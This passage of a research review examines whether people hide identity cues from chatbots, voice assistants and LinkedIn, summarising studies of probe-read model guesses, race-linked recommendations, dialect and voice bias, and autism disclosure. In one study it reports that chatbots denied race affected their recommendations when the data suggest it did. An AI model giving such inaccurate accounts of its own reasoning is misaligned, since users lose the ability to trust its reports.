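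Pasted text can lead a chatbot to store more personal details. When the details were in a pasted document containing words such as "remember", Copilot stored 65% of them, up from 40%. Claude stored half of the identifying details, though it had stored no names, email addresses or phone numbers from ordinary chats. A user who pastes in an old email for editing could therefore add to the chatbot's memory without meaning to.

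### Reading a model's guess

A model's guess about a user need not appear in any memory entry. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can sometimes read a guess from these. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did so with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model. They used linear probes, simple formulas that turn activations into a probability:

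p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·x))

Here x is a list of 5,120 activations, θ is a list of weights that the probe learns in training, and θ·x is the sum you get by multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If the sum is 0, the probability that the user is, for example, female is 50%, and if the sum is 2, it is 88%. The researchers trained the probes on chats in which language models played users of known age, gender, education and social class. To read a guess, they added the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the user's last message and applied the probe at that point. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on chats not used in training.

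A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers altered the activations to shift the model's guess about the user and looked at whether its answers changed. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the model first suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its guess toward low social class, it answered that there were no direct flights.

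They then built a dashboard that showed users the model's guesses about them and let users override those guesses. Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, used it to plan an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. One woman was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile".

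In Goffman's terms, she had to pass as a man to get the better answer. But the evidence is a handful of chats with a model that is now old, and another run might have produced a longer answer anyway. The dashboard also requires access to the model's activations, so users of commercial chatbots can't use one unless the company builds it.

### Miso soup and other clues

These probes were trained on chats in which a language model played the user. A model playing a female user will probably talk about stereotypically female things, so the probes may learn stereotypes along with gender. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) separated stated identity from stereotypes in 14,000 simulated chats with three small open models. Each simulated user either stated an identity at the start or did not, then asked for six pieces of advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or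 character traits. Some of these were neutral, such as bread, and some were stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

When users hadn't stated their race, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted "Asian" in 98.8% of the chats with stereotypically Asian interests and in 7.4% of the neutral ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When asked directly, with questions like "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user with stereotypically Asian interests asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

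Stating an identity at the start usually weakened the stereotype but didn't always remove it. When white or non-binary users mentioned things associated with another group, Gemma's probe pointed to that other group in 56% to 74% of chats and to the stated one in 24% to 39%. Llama's probe assigned the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of chats. Visible answers changed less, and only Gemma consistently mentioned the wrong gender more often, in an additional 8% to 26% of answers to questions where gender mattered.

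These users stated their identity before they mentioned the stereotyped interests. Correcting a wrong assumption afterward, for example by replying "I'm a man, actually", might work better because the correction would come last, but the study didn't test that. Also, not every probe reading reflects a real assumption about the user. In neutral chats, the age probes for Llama and Gemma drifted toward "child" for no obvious reason.

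The researchers also tried to correct the models' guesses by altering their activations. This worked well when they pushed the models toward the stated group, but mostly failed when they pushed them toward "no information", after which the answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. That is discouraging for users who would prefer the model not to guess their race or gender at all.

### Recommendations that follow race

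In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested whether such guesses affect advice. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven chatbots, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asking for universities to apply to or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others implied it by writing in dialect or mentioning something associated with a group, such as a sport or a charity. The rest gave no cue.

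For each answer, the researchers used official population figures to calculate the average share of the user's own group in the recommended places. If a chatbot suggests three neighbourhoods where 10%, 20% and 30% of residents are Black, a Black user's score is 20%. Stating a race raised the score most for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Mentioning an associated sport or charity raised it less, but still by a statistically significant amount. Dialect made little or no difference, so for these requests a user who removed the dialect but still mentioned the sport would have left in the cue that affected the recommendations.

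The researchers then asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer to Black users was no, the recommended neighbourhoods were still 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% for users who gave no cue. When the answer was yes, the figure was 36.5%. If users had only implied their race, the chatbots' answers acknowledged its influence at most 7.7% of the time. Asking a chatbot is therefore a poor way to find out whether a cue affected its recommendations.

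Some of these denials may be fair. A person who volunteers for a charity in Black neighbourhoods might want to live near it, whatever their race. The chatbot may have been responding to the charity rather than to a guess about the person's race, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Removing every cue got rid of the racial stereotypes, but the answers were close to those for white users, who were recommended much the same places whether or not they stated their race. A Black student who hides his race would be treated like a white student, which is what he wants if he fears being steered to worse universities. If he wanted to hear about historically Black colleges, he would have to ask.

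### When researchers remove the cue

There are few direct tests of masking, and in most of them software does the hiding. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, built a program that deletes identity phrases from a prompt if they don't affect the answer. For example, if a user mentions being in high school and then asks about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, it removes the mention of school and keeps the word "Jewish". They tested it on three open models with 18 stated identities and four sets of questions, and measured bias as

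B = (|s₁ − s̄| + |s₂ − s̄| + … + |s₁₈ − s̄|) / 18

where each s is the model's score for users with one identity and s̄ is the average of all 18. If there were only three identities, with scores of 78%, 80% and 82%, the bias would be (2 + 0 + 2) / 3, or about 1.3 percentage points.

The program reduced this bias by 77% on average. For Llama 3.3 70B on questions about common misconceptions, the bias fell from 0.89 to 0.15 points. Accuracy was 80.5%, almost the same as the 80.3% for questions that had never contained an identity.

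This result is less impressive than it sounds because, if the program worked perfectly, all 18 users would send the same question and only chance could make their scores differ. The remaining bias comes partly from the program's mistakes, such as keeping "full-time worker" in a question about working hours. For users, deleting a phrase that reveals their identity is safer than telling the model to ignore it. Instructing the model to ignore identity reduced the bias by only 11% on the misconception questions and increased it by 32% on a test of harmful requests.

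Dialect is harder to remove automatically. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the standard English versions and 71.6% of the AAE ones. Much of this gap came from the planning problems, where GPT-4o's success rate fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the overall gap from 11.6 percentage points to 4.3.

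Telling the models to rephrase each problem in standard English before solving it generally helped with both versions, but they still did worse on rephrased AAE than on the original standard English, and their answers were longer and more expensive. A user who can write both would therefore get more accurate answers by writing the problem in standard English than by leaving the translation to the model, which would recover only part of the loss.

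However, the standard versions came from well-known public tests, which the models may have seen in training. The AAE versions were new, so some of the gap may be due to unfamiliar text. The researchers partly addressed this by adding errors to the standard versions until they were as hard for the models to predict as the AAE versions. The larger models still did worse on the AAE versions.

Dash and colleagues trained models to rewrite a user's question so that ChatGPT would have nothing sensitive to remember. More than 94% of the rewritten questions achieved this and stayed close to the original meaning. But Dash and colleagues measured only how similar the questions were, not whether the answers were as good.

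Incomplete masking may also do no harm. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine open models on 620 anonymous résumés for jobs in Sydney. The résumés differed only in a short section on activities and interests, which in most cases pointed to an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. The models identified the intended background about 76% of the time. They always identified it from obvious clues, and did so from subtle clues between 9% and 69% of the time, depending on the model. But the suitability scores of minority candidates differed from those of Anglo candidates by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

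An earlier test of anonymous résumés found that models ranked demographic groups in a fairly consistent order, but the format of a test can produce such a result. When Chen and Xiao forced nine models to choose between two résumés, the models mostly picked whichever came first, and the results looked like severe discrimination against minority candidates. Seven of the nine declared a tie at least 94% of the time when that option was available.

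### Voice

Users who speak to a model can withhold their name, but they still have to use their voice. Older voice assistants turn speech into text before a language model processes it, which discards the pitch and tone, but newer audio models process the sound itself. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o Audio, on 1,370 recordings in matched pairs, in which a man and a woman of similar age and accent said the same words. For each recording, the model had to choose which of two terms, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", or "logical" or "emotional", better described the speaker.

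The researchers measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio:

LOR = ln [ (a × d) / (b × c) ]

For male speakers, a is the number of times the model chose the stereotypically male term and b is the number of times it chose the female one. For female speakers, c and d are the same two counts. Suppose a model chooses the male term for 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio is (60 × 55) / (40 × 45), or 1.83, and the score is its logarithm, 0.61. A score of zero means the speaker's gender made no difference.

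Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest scores, 0.63 for professions and 0.34 for adjectives. Three of the eight models showed no significant bias. The researchers also gave the models the same words as text, attributed to someone with a typically male or female first name. With text, Gemini's score for professions fell to 0.23. Every model except GPT-4o Audio stereotyped more with voice than with text, by an average of 0.11 for professions and 0.14 for adjectives.

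Models that were better at detecting gender also stereotyped more. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the speaker's gender 99% of the time, while two of the models with no significant bias were right 36% and 53.5% of the time. (GPT-4o Audio was excluded from this comparison because it refused to guess.) Some link is inevitable, because a model can't apply a gender stereotype to a voice if it can't tell the gender. But with only seven models, it is unclear whether better detection makes stereotyping worse or whether more capable models do more of both. Standard tests of audio models reward gender recognition, so developers have a reason to improve it.

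As in the dialect studies, the models were judging a speaker rather than helping one, so the results don't show that a woman who asks Gemini aloud for career advice gets worse advice than a man.

Changing the pitch of a voice worked well to hide the speaker's gender. Gemini chose the stereotypically female profession for 49.9% of the lowest-pitched recordings and 68.2% of the highest-pitched ones. The researchers then lowered the highest voices to the pitch of the lowest and repeated the test with adjectives. Gemini chose the stereotypically female adjective for 47.1% of the altered voices and 46.6% of the naturally low ones, and no model showed a significant difference. The researchers have not tested whether altered speech is harder for a model to understand. Typing avoids revealing a voice, but voice input is most useful to people who find typing difficult, such as those with limited literacy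 or a motor impairment.

Holtermann and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 Americans, half of them aged 60 or over. Of these, 34% said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them, but 43.6% said they would avoid a voice system if they learned that it inferred traits such as gender or ethnicity and used them to shape its answers. Among people who had never used a chatbot, 42.8% expressed strong concern, compared with 8.3% of daily users. Men had about 35% lower odds than women of giving a more reluctant answer.

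These are answers to a hypothetical question, and many people keep using products they say they would avoid. The survey also didn't ask what people would do instead, so it doesn't show how many would mask their voice by switching to typing to get fairer answers, rather than stop using the chatbot altogether.

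## Do people mask their identity for other automated systems?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from sending messages to models, but researchers and journalists have observed the users of other automated systems more closely. Many people change how they speak to voice assistants, and in late 2025 a wave of women on LinkedIn presented themselves as men, hoping more people would see their posts. In experiments, people have behaved differently depending on what researchers told them about an algorithm. But many of these people wanted to be understood or rated well, and were not hiding who they are.

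### Talking to a machine that mishears

Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa rely on speech recognition software, which makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) cites a test in which systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft had error rates up to twice as high for Black Americans as for white speakers of standard English.

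Mengesha's team asked 30 Black Americans to keep a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology, and 28 said they changed how they spoke in order to be understood. When asked whether they had to do so because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, 15 of the 28 agreed and 9 disagreed, 8 of them strongly.

These shares don't apply to Black users in general, because the team picked people who already ran into errors and blamed the errors on how they speak. Most of them were bound to have tried speaking differently. It is also unclear what they changed about their speech. One man said he spoke clearly and avoided slang, but Mengesha and colleagues leave to later research whether people like him alter features of their dialect. The team cites evidence that speakers lengthen their vowels after a device mishears them, a change unrelated to regional dialect.

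Almost anyone may speak differently to a device than to a person. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* found that both age groups spoke at a higher pitch and took longer over their sentences when they addressed a smart speaker. The diary study had no white participants for comparison, so it cannot show that Black users change their speech more than white users do.

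Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *It’s Kind of Like Code-Switching*, had 30 older Black adults from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit ask a Google Home smart speaker health questions. Participants said they had to code-switch (change languages, or varieties of one language, to suit the listener) with the device, for example by avoiding "gonna" and "fixin" or speaking with less inflection. One compared this to what they already did all the time with people.

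More than half of the participants had never used a smart speaker, and some assumed before they tried it that they would have to speak something closer to standard English. One said, "You must speak standard English to be understood by it. I would imagine." Similarly, many of the workers in Deloitte's survey had begun covering before they joined their current employer.

The device also failed for reasons unrelated to dialect. All but two participants had trouble with the phrase that wakes it, and it sometimes answered before people had finished their question. Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains many of the breakdowns better than age or inexperience does, but they couldn't test this because the study had no white participants of the same age.

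### Who switches, who stops and who refuses

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) reports what 215 people in four places said they do when speech recognition fails. The participants were mostly Black in Atlanta, Black or French Creole on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean Hispanic or Black in Miami Beach, and Native American in Tucson.

| When the system fails | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) |
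|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 87.2% | 75.4% | 83.7% | 84.0% |
| Code-switch or change speech in any way | 58.1% | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |
| Slow down | Not asked | 68.9% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| Change words or phrases | Not asked | 54.1% | 60.5% | 72.0% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 16.3% | 26.2% | 46.5% | 28.0% |
| Stop using the technology | 47.7% | 36.1% | 55.8% | 80.0% |

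The African American and Native American speakers were the most aware of a burden to code-switch. Speakers in Miami Beach tended to talk about their friends' experiences. Those on the Gulf Coast blamed themselves the most and were the most likely to accept the failures and carry on, which fits their low rate of stopping.

Liang and Wassink take the last row to mean that people abandon speech recognition altogether. But all participants had said they used voice technology regularly, and the question was about what they do when it fails. Some may have meant that they give up on voice for one task and type instead. The groups were also small, and the 80% in Tucson is 20 people.

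Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) mainly studied computer-generated voices in *It's not a representation of me*, but they also interviewed 26 people about their accents. When one interviewee asked a voice assistant to set a timer, it searched the web instead. It set the timer only after the interviewee switched from an Indian accent to an American one. Another interviewee, who had an African accent, gave up on a voice assistant after several failed attempts.

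Ten of the 26 said they resisted changing their voice or accent. The ten included all six people with African accents and none of the Americans or Australians. They were talking about life in general, not about machines, but one of them was the person who had given up on the voice assistant. Another, from Wales, often exaggerated their accent to challenge people who took it as a sign of stupidity.

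### Understood, or treated fairly?

Most of these speakers seem to have wanted to be understood. Repeating a command or saying it more slowly doesn't hide anything. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75.5% said they would provide voice samples to improve recognition of their dialect, and 6.6% said no. People who wanted to hide their dialect from the system probably wouldn't offer recordings of it, although they may feel safer giving a sample to researchers than using the same voice with a device that acts on it.

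One Gulf Coast speaker came closer to masking: "Yeah, I put on my white voice when I use it." This speaker deliberately changes a racial cue to get better service, but the reason they gave was speed. They did it when they wanted Siri's response "to be immediate", and they would no longer have that reason if Siri understood their usual voice just as quickly.

More than half of Liang and Wassink's participants reported cultural, ethnic or racial exclusion, but they mostly described a system that couldn't understand them, not one that understood them and treated them worse because of their background. None of these studies reports asking people whether they would still switch if the device always understood them. Anyone who said yes would probably be masking, or following an old habit.

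### Women who posed as men on LinkedIn

On LinkedIn, software decides how many people see a post. In 2025, the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans asked two men to publish the same content as they did, at the same time. According to Rosseinsky's *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn*, the men's posts had much higher reach, even though the men had about 9,400 followers between them and the women had more than 154,000.

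Other women then tried posing as men. Some changed only the gender in their settings, while others changed their pronouns, name or photograph, or had AI rewrite their profiles in more masculine language. AFP's *Women don fake mustaches in LinkedIn 'gender bias' fight* (2025) reports that one of the agency's own journalists switched her setting to male and gained thousands of impressions compared with the week before. (An impression is one showing of a post.)

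Telford reviewed hundreds of posts and comments for *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* and found that some women and men who tried the experiment saw no meaningful change.

| User | What she changed | What she reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, profile text and the wording of old posts | Views up 399% in a week | Rosseinsky |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only | Impressions more than doubled over about three months | Rosseinsky |
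| Jo Dalton | Pronouns | Reach up 244% | AFP |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting | A reposted text rose from under 150 impressions to 30,717 | Telford |
| Cass Cooper | Profile presented as a man's | Reach fell | Telford |

Cooper, a Black writer, had noticed that the women reporting gains were white and suspected that race would affect the result. Telford writes that Cooper's reach fell drastically when she presented as a white man and fell further when she presented as a Black man. Rosseinsky mentions only the change of gender, which Cooper thought made her a Black man on the site. In both accounts, posing as a man did not help her.

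LinkedIn denies that its software uses gender to rank posts, and says that changing the gender on a profile does not affect the feed or search results. It says the ranking depends on hundreds of other signals, such as a user's industry, network and activity, and that it regularly checks millions of posts for gender disparities.

Even if all of this is true, women could still be at a disadvantage. Men make up 57% of LinkedIn's users, and software that learns from what users respond to could favour a writing style more common among men. LinkedIn had also recently added large language models to the systems that classify and distribute posts. If style is the cause, rewriting a post would help but changing the gender setting would not. Cornish's results fit this explanation, but Ayling's don't, because she says she kept writing the same way.

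### Why the trials can't settle it

Cornish changed her gender setting, her profile and her posts together, so any of them could have caused the rise. Ayling changed only one thing, but her reach could have grown over three months for other reasons. A post's reach also depends on its subject, its timing and who shares it. Several of the women tried the switch after a slump, and an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one anyway. The women's followers also saw the new names and photographs, and may have reacted to them even if the software didn't.

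People with dramatic results are also more likely to publish them. Suppose 1,000 women switch their setting and it has no effect, but reach would have doubled that week anyway for 100 of them. If most of those 100 honestly report the increase and few of the other 900 post their results, the switch will seem to have increased reach.

A fair test would use several hundred accounts that post as usual and set the gender shown on each profile by coin toss every week. This would show whether the gender setting matters. To find out whether writing style matters, researchers would have to randomise the wording separately.

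Many of these women were masking, whether or not LinkedIn's software treats men and women differently, because they changed cues to their gender in the hope of better treatment. Others may have done it mainly as a test or a protest. In Goffman's terms, the women who masked were trying to pass, but often only to the algorithm. A woman who posts a photograph of herself in a stick-on moustache isn't fooling her followers. Similarly, a chatbot user can hide something from the model that all their friends know.

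Other users' posts spread the belief that posing as a man worked, and they could have spread it in the same way if it were false. People may mask because they believe a system is biased, whether or not it is, so the number who mask is a poor measure of its bias.

### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

The women on LinkedIn chose whether to take part, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random what each person is told. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies, with 13,342 participants in total, on how people present themselves to an AI.

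In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college. The researchers told some that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the rest that a person would. Participants then rated how analytically and how intuitively they would approach it, on scales from 1 to 7. Those assigned to the AI described themselves as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82).

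The researchers thought that people did this because they expect an AI to value analytical traits. To check, they asked participants what the assessor would value and ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through something in between, here a belief:

indirect effect = a × b

where a is how much the AI assessor raised the belief that analytical traits count (1.61 points) and b is how much more analytical people said they would be for each extra point of that belief (0.18 points). The product is about 0.3, so the belief could account for roughly 70% of the total difference of 0.41. But the researchers measured the belief and did not assign it at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between the two assessors.

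In a later study, the researchers asked a third group to describe themselves without any assessment. People facing AI assessment described themselves as more analytical than this group did, which suggests that the prospect of it changed how they described themselves. Among a representative sample of 1,166 Americans, the effect was stronger in younger people but didn't vary significantly with how much people knew about AI.

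The effect seems to be smaller in real applications. The team advertised two versions of an event-planning job on Upwork, a site for freelancers. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 among those told that an AI would assess them and 4.02 among those told that a person would, but the team couldn't guarantee random assignment. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a game-based recruitment test, those who suspected that an algorithm was involved reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more. The correlation was 0.12, so suspicion accounts for about 1.4% of the variation.

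Goergen and colleagues point out that the belief behind the effect may be wrong, because AI systems are getting better at detecting and interpreting emotion. An applicant who hides their intuition could therefore get a worse assessment.

These participants weren't masking in the sense used here, because being analytical isn't an identity cue. But the résumé-whitening experiments also found that applicants change how they present themselves based on what they expect of the reader. Someone who expects an AI to be less prejudiced than a human recruiter might hide their race less from the AI but play down their intuition more.

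### Steering a recommender

A recruiter may judge an applicant only once, but a recommendation algorithm keeps learning from what its users do. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, studied whether people take this into account. They define a naive user as one who reacts to each song or video only according to how rewarding that reaction is now. A strategic user also thinks about what the algorithm will recommend next, and tries to maximise

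U₁ + U₂ + … + U_T

where U₁ is the benefit from the current recommendation, U₂ the benefit from the next one, and T the number of recommendations. Suppose that watching a cat video is worth 3 points now, but the user expects it to make the algorithm replace five later videos worth 2 points each with cat videos worth 1 point each. Watching gains 3 points and loses 5, so a strategic user skips the video. If there were no later recommendations, T would be 1 and the same user would watch it.

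To test this, the researchers built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people over two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. People in the first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as people in the second. The player chose songs at random throughout, so participants were responding to what they had been told rather than to differences in the songs.

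Some participants may have taken the message as a request to click more. But the researchers also told a randomly chosen half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This group behaved differently from the rest on almost every measure, which obedience alone does not easily explain.

In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they did similar things in everyday life. Some used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods, and some hid their tastes so the algorithm wouldn't pigeonhole them. They were mostly trying to get better recommendations, and the survey did not ask whether they were hiding their race, religion or gender.

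### What carries over to chatbots

Both the AI-assessment and the music experiments changed what people believed about a machine, and their behaviour changed too. Chatbot users probably also act on their beliefs, but they have fewer chances to test them. A voice assistant that mishears a command may say it didn't understand, and LinkedIn shows users how many impressions each post got. A chatbot gives no such feedback, so its users may keep habits they learned with other machines. Someone who has used a "white voice" with Siri for years may keep using it with a chatbot that understands their usual voice.

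A chatbot with memory resembles a recommender system, because what a user reveals today can affect later answers. A Muslim user might avoid asking about fasting so that religion won't affect the chatbot's answer to a question about mortgages next month. If users think ahead as Cen's participants did, they should hide more when they know the chatbot will remember the chat than when they know it won't. But people who care only about privacy would do the same.

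Most chatbot users also have less at stake than a job applicant, because they are asking for help, not competing for a job. Users probably feel the most pressure to make a good impression when their requests involve judging them, such as whether they are qualified for a job or what salary they could ask for.

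## Do chatbot users hide who they are?

Some users say they would hide their identity from a chatbot, but in the accounts below, no one reports having done so to get a fairer answer. Several tell chatbots things they hide from friends and neighbours. Others stay away from chatbots, or leave out personal details to protect their privacy. Researchers have also compared how people write to chatbots with how they write to each other, but their measures can't detect whether users are hiding their identity.

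### Advice that turns cautious

In autism research, "masking" usually means hiding autistic traits from other people, which many autistic people do because of stigma. Whether to tell a chatbot that one is autistic is a separate decision. An autistic user who asks how to handle a quarrel at work may want the answer to take autism into account, but may also fear a stereotyped reply. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, measured how disclosing autism changes a model's advice and then discussed the results with 11 autistic adults.

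The team collected 12 stereotypes about autistic people, for example that they are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance, and wrote a dilemma for each. In the introversion dilemma, coworkers invite the user out for drinks after a draining day, and the user asks whether to go. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma. The same models then had to answer every variation by picking one of two options.

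Each variation had four versions, in which the user said they were autistic, gave no self-description, stated the stereotypical trait ("I have poor social skills"), or stated its opposite. Running all four versions of the 1,440 variations ten times on each of six models produced about 345,000 responses. The two trait versions checked whether the trait itself affected the advice. If a model gives introverts and extroverts the same advice about the drinks, you couldn't tell from its advice whether it assumes autistic users are introverts. Stating the trait changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, while disclosing autism did so in 36.

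The researchers measured the size of the change as

gap = |P₁ − P₀| / max(P₁, P₀)

where P₁ is how often the model recommends an option when the user discloses autism, and P₀ how often it does so when the user doesn't. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to decline the invitation 74.4% of the time after disclosure and 15.5% of the time without it. The gap is (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4, or 0.79. Because the measure is relative, a change from 5% to 10% would give a gap of 0.5 even though it affects only one answer in twenty. The gap also depends on which option you count. If Claude's other answers all recommended going, the same change measured by acceptances is 0.70. The raw percentages are a better guide to what users would experience.

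On average, the six models recommended declining invitations about 2.4 times as often when users disclosed autism. They also steered these users toward familiar choices, toward staying home instead of going on a date, and away from confronting people. In each of these four areas, at least five of the six models changed their advice significantly. Disclosure had little effect in dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence. Here a stated identity changed which action the models recommended, whereas in the audits of users in distress it mostly changed how a model explained a problem.

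Stereotypes explain only part of this. If models simply treated autistic users as having the stereotypical trait, disclosing autism should have the largest effect in the dilemmas where stating the trait has the largest effect. The average correlation between the two effects was weak, ranging from 0.01 for Qwen3 235B to 0.33 for DeepSeek-V3. Wohn and colleagues suggest that the models also tend to treat autism as a medical problem and to tailor their answers to what autistic users supposedly want to hear.

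Real conversations may differ from this test. Language models wrote the dilemmas, and a chatbot that can write freely might discuss both options instead of choosing one. The six models are also well behind current ones. But with these models, a user who wanted encouragement to go out would have had a good reason not to mention autism.

### Would autistic users still disclose?

Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic Americans aged 22 to 65, two of whom never used chatbots. The interviewer, who is also autistic, showed them charts from the audit and pairs of full answers written with and without disclosure of autism. The participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One woman was furious that a model had discouraged an autistic user from asking someone out. Another appreciated the caution because she didn't want a chatbot to push her into something that would lead to burnout. One man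 noticed that some answers praised other users for standing out but urged autistic users to blend in, in effect advising them to mask around other people.

Many participants who had seen the results only as a chart assumed that the model's reasoning was biased or condescending, but judged it more kindly after reading its explanation. Users' beliefs about a model's fairness may therefore depend on how well it justifies its reasoning, which is different from how fairly it treats them.

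Most of the 11 participants said they would disclose their autism when asking for advice about other people, even though they had just seen how disclosure changed the answers. A woman in her sixties decided during the interview that she would tell ChatGPT she was autistic as soon as the interview ended. A man who expected "conservative, safe advice" leaned toward disclosing anyway. Only one participant said he would not. He thought the model might rephrase what it gave him, and he preferred to ask further questions if the first answer wasn't what he wanted.

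His reason fits the definition of masking, since he would withhold a cue to keep the answer from changing. But he was speaking hypothetically, just after researchers had shown him evidence of the effect. He also used chatbots only a few times a month, for productivity, so he may seldom face the choice.

Others suggested a compromise. The man who leaned toward disclosing also proposed describing his traits, such as being logical and struggling in social situations, without naming autism. This would hide the diagnosis but still give the model the information it needs. It wouldn't stop the advice from changing, because the models in the audit responded to stated traits in more cases than to autism, although that comparison set each trait against its opposite, which makes a difference easier to find. But the model would at least be responding to something the user had said about himself.

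One of the two people who never used chatbots advised asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. A woman said she might disclose her autism in one of ChatGPT's temporary chats, which she compared to a browser's incognito mode. Her stated reason was that she didn't want her autism to shape the chatbot's later responses, so she would be masking it in her other conversations.

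### Telling a chatbot what people don't know

In *I had nobody to turn to*, Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+, in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for advice on mental health, sexual health and relationships. One question was "How comfortable would you feel mentioning your gender identity to an AI chatbot?", with five options from "very comfortable" to "very uncomfortable". The paper doesn't report the answers, which would be some of the most direct evidence on disclosure. Its findings on disclosure come from participants' written comments.

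In those comments, several LGBTQ+ people described chatbots as safer to talk to than the people around them. One, who was in the closet at the time, asked a chatbot instead of a friend how their sexual orientation might change after transitioning. A lesbian respondent in a rural, religious area had considered asking a chatbot about identifying as non-binary. The respondent preferred an "unbiased, non-judging chatbot" to a person who might be biased, and also expected better information from it.

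These people tell the chatbot what they hide from their neighbours. If they do this because they think it is unbiased, they could be mistaken, like the job seekers who trusted employers' diversity statements.

Wohn and colleagues cite two earlier studies that found similar attitudes. In *It's the only thing I can trust* (2024), JiWoong Jang and colleagues found that autistic workers preferred a chatbot's advice about communication at work to a person's. They liked its structured answers and earnest tone, although some thought it jumped to wrong conclusions about them. In *Unlock Life with a Chat(GPT)* (2024), Dasom Choi and colleagues found that some autistic users felt they had to disclose their autism to get relevant advice. Others feared that if they did, the model would stigmatize them or a leak would expose them.

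A user who fears stigma from the model has a clear motive to mask. Wohn's summary of the study doesn't report how many people felt this way or whether any of them hid their autism from a chatbot as a result.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that before chatbots, many people asked sensitive questions from "throwaway" Reddit accounts. Hiding a name this way makes it easier to write "I'm gay". A researcher who saw only the missing name might count such a user as concealing their identity, even though the user hid their name to reveal a more important cue.

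Four of the LGBTQ+ respondents were reluctant to tell a chatbot about their identity for privacy reasons. One transgender man, who otherwise felt positively about chatbots, feared that the government might use them to track transgender people, and tried not to leave a record.

### Staying away

LGBTQ+ respondents also used chatbots less. Hobbs and colleagues asked about 15 situations, such as coping with a major life change or setting boundaries in a new relationship. On average, LGBTQ+ respondents were 8.5 percentage points less likely than the others to have used a chatbot in a given situation (95% interval from 18.6 points less likely to 0.5 points more likely). They were 10 points less likely to have used one for relationship advice, and that interval excluded zero.

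This is weak evidence of a general difference, since only 13 respondents were not LGBTQ+. The researchers also recruited some of the transgender respondents separately, and only in the United States. When they adjusted for whether respondents lived there, the overall difference fell to 6.9 points and the difference for relationship advice was no longer clear.

Avoiding chatbots could be a response to expected bias, though it isn't masking. Only two respondents mentioned biased models when explaining why they wouldn't use a chatbot. More often, people preferred human support, worried about their data, disliked how readily chatbots agree with them, or disliked AI altogether. Just 12% of LGBTQ+ respondents had asked or would ask a chatbot for tips before a new sexual experience, compared with an average of 39% for the other relationship questions. One called the idea "gross", an objection unrelated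 to fairness.

Among the transgender respondents, 33.3% felt positive about chatbots overall, compared with 72.5% of the other LGBTQ+ respondents. A study that recruits only regular chatbot users would therefore miss many of the people who trust chatbots least. If those people would also be the most likely to mask, it would underestimate how many people are inclined to do so.

### Black users of writing tools

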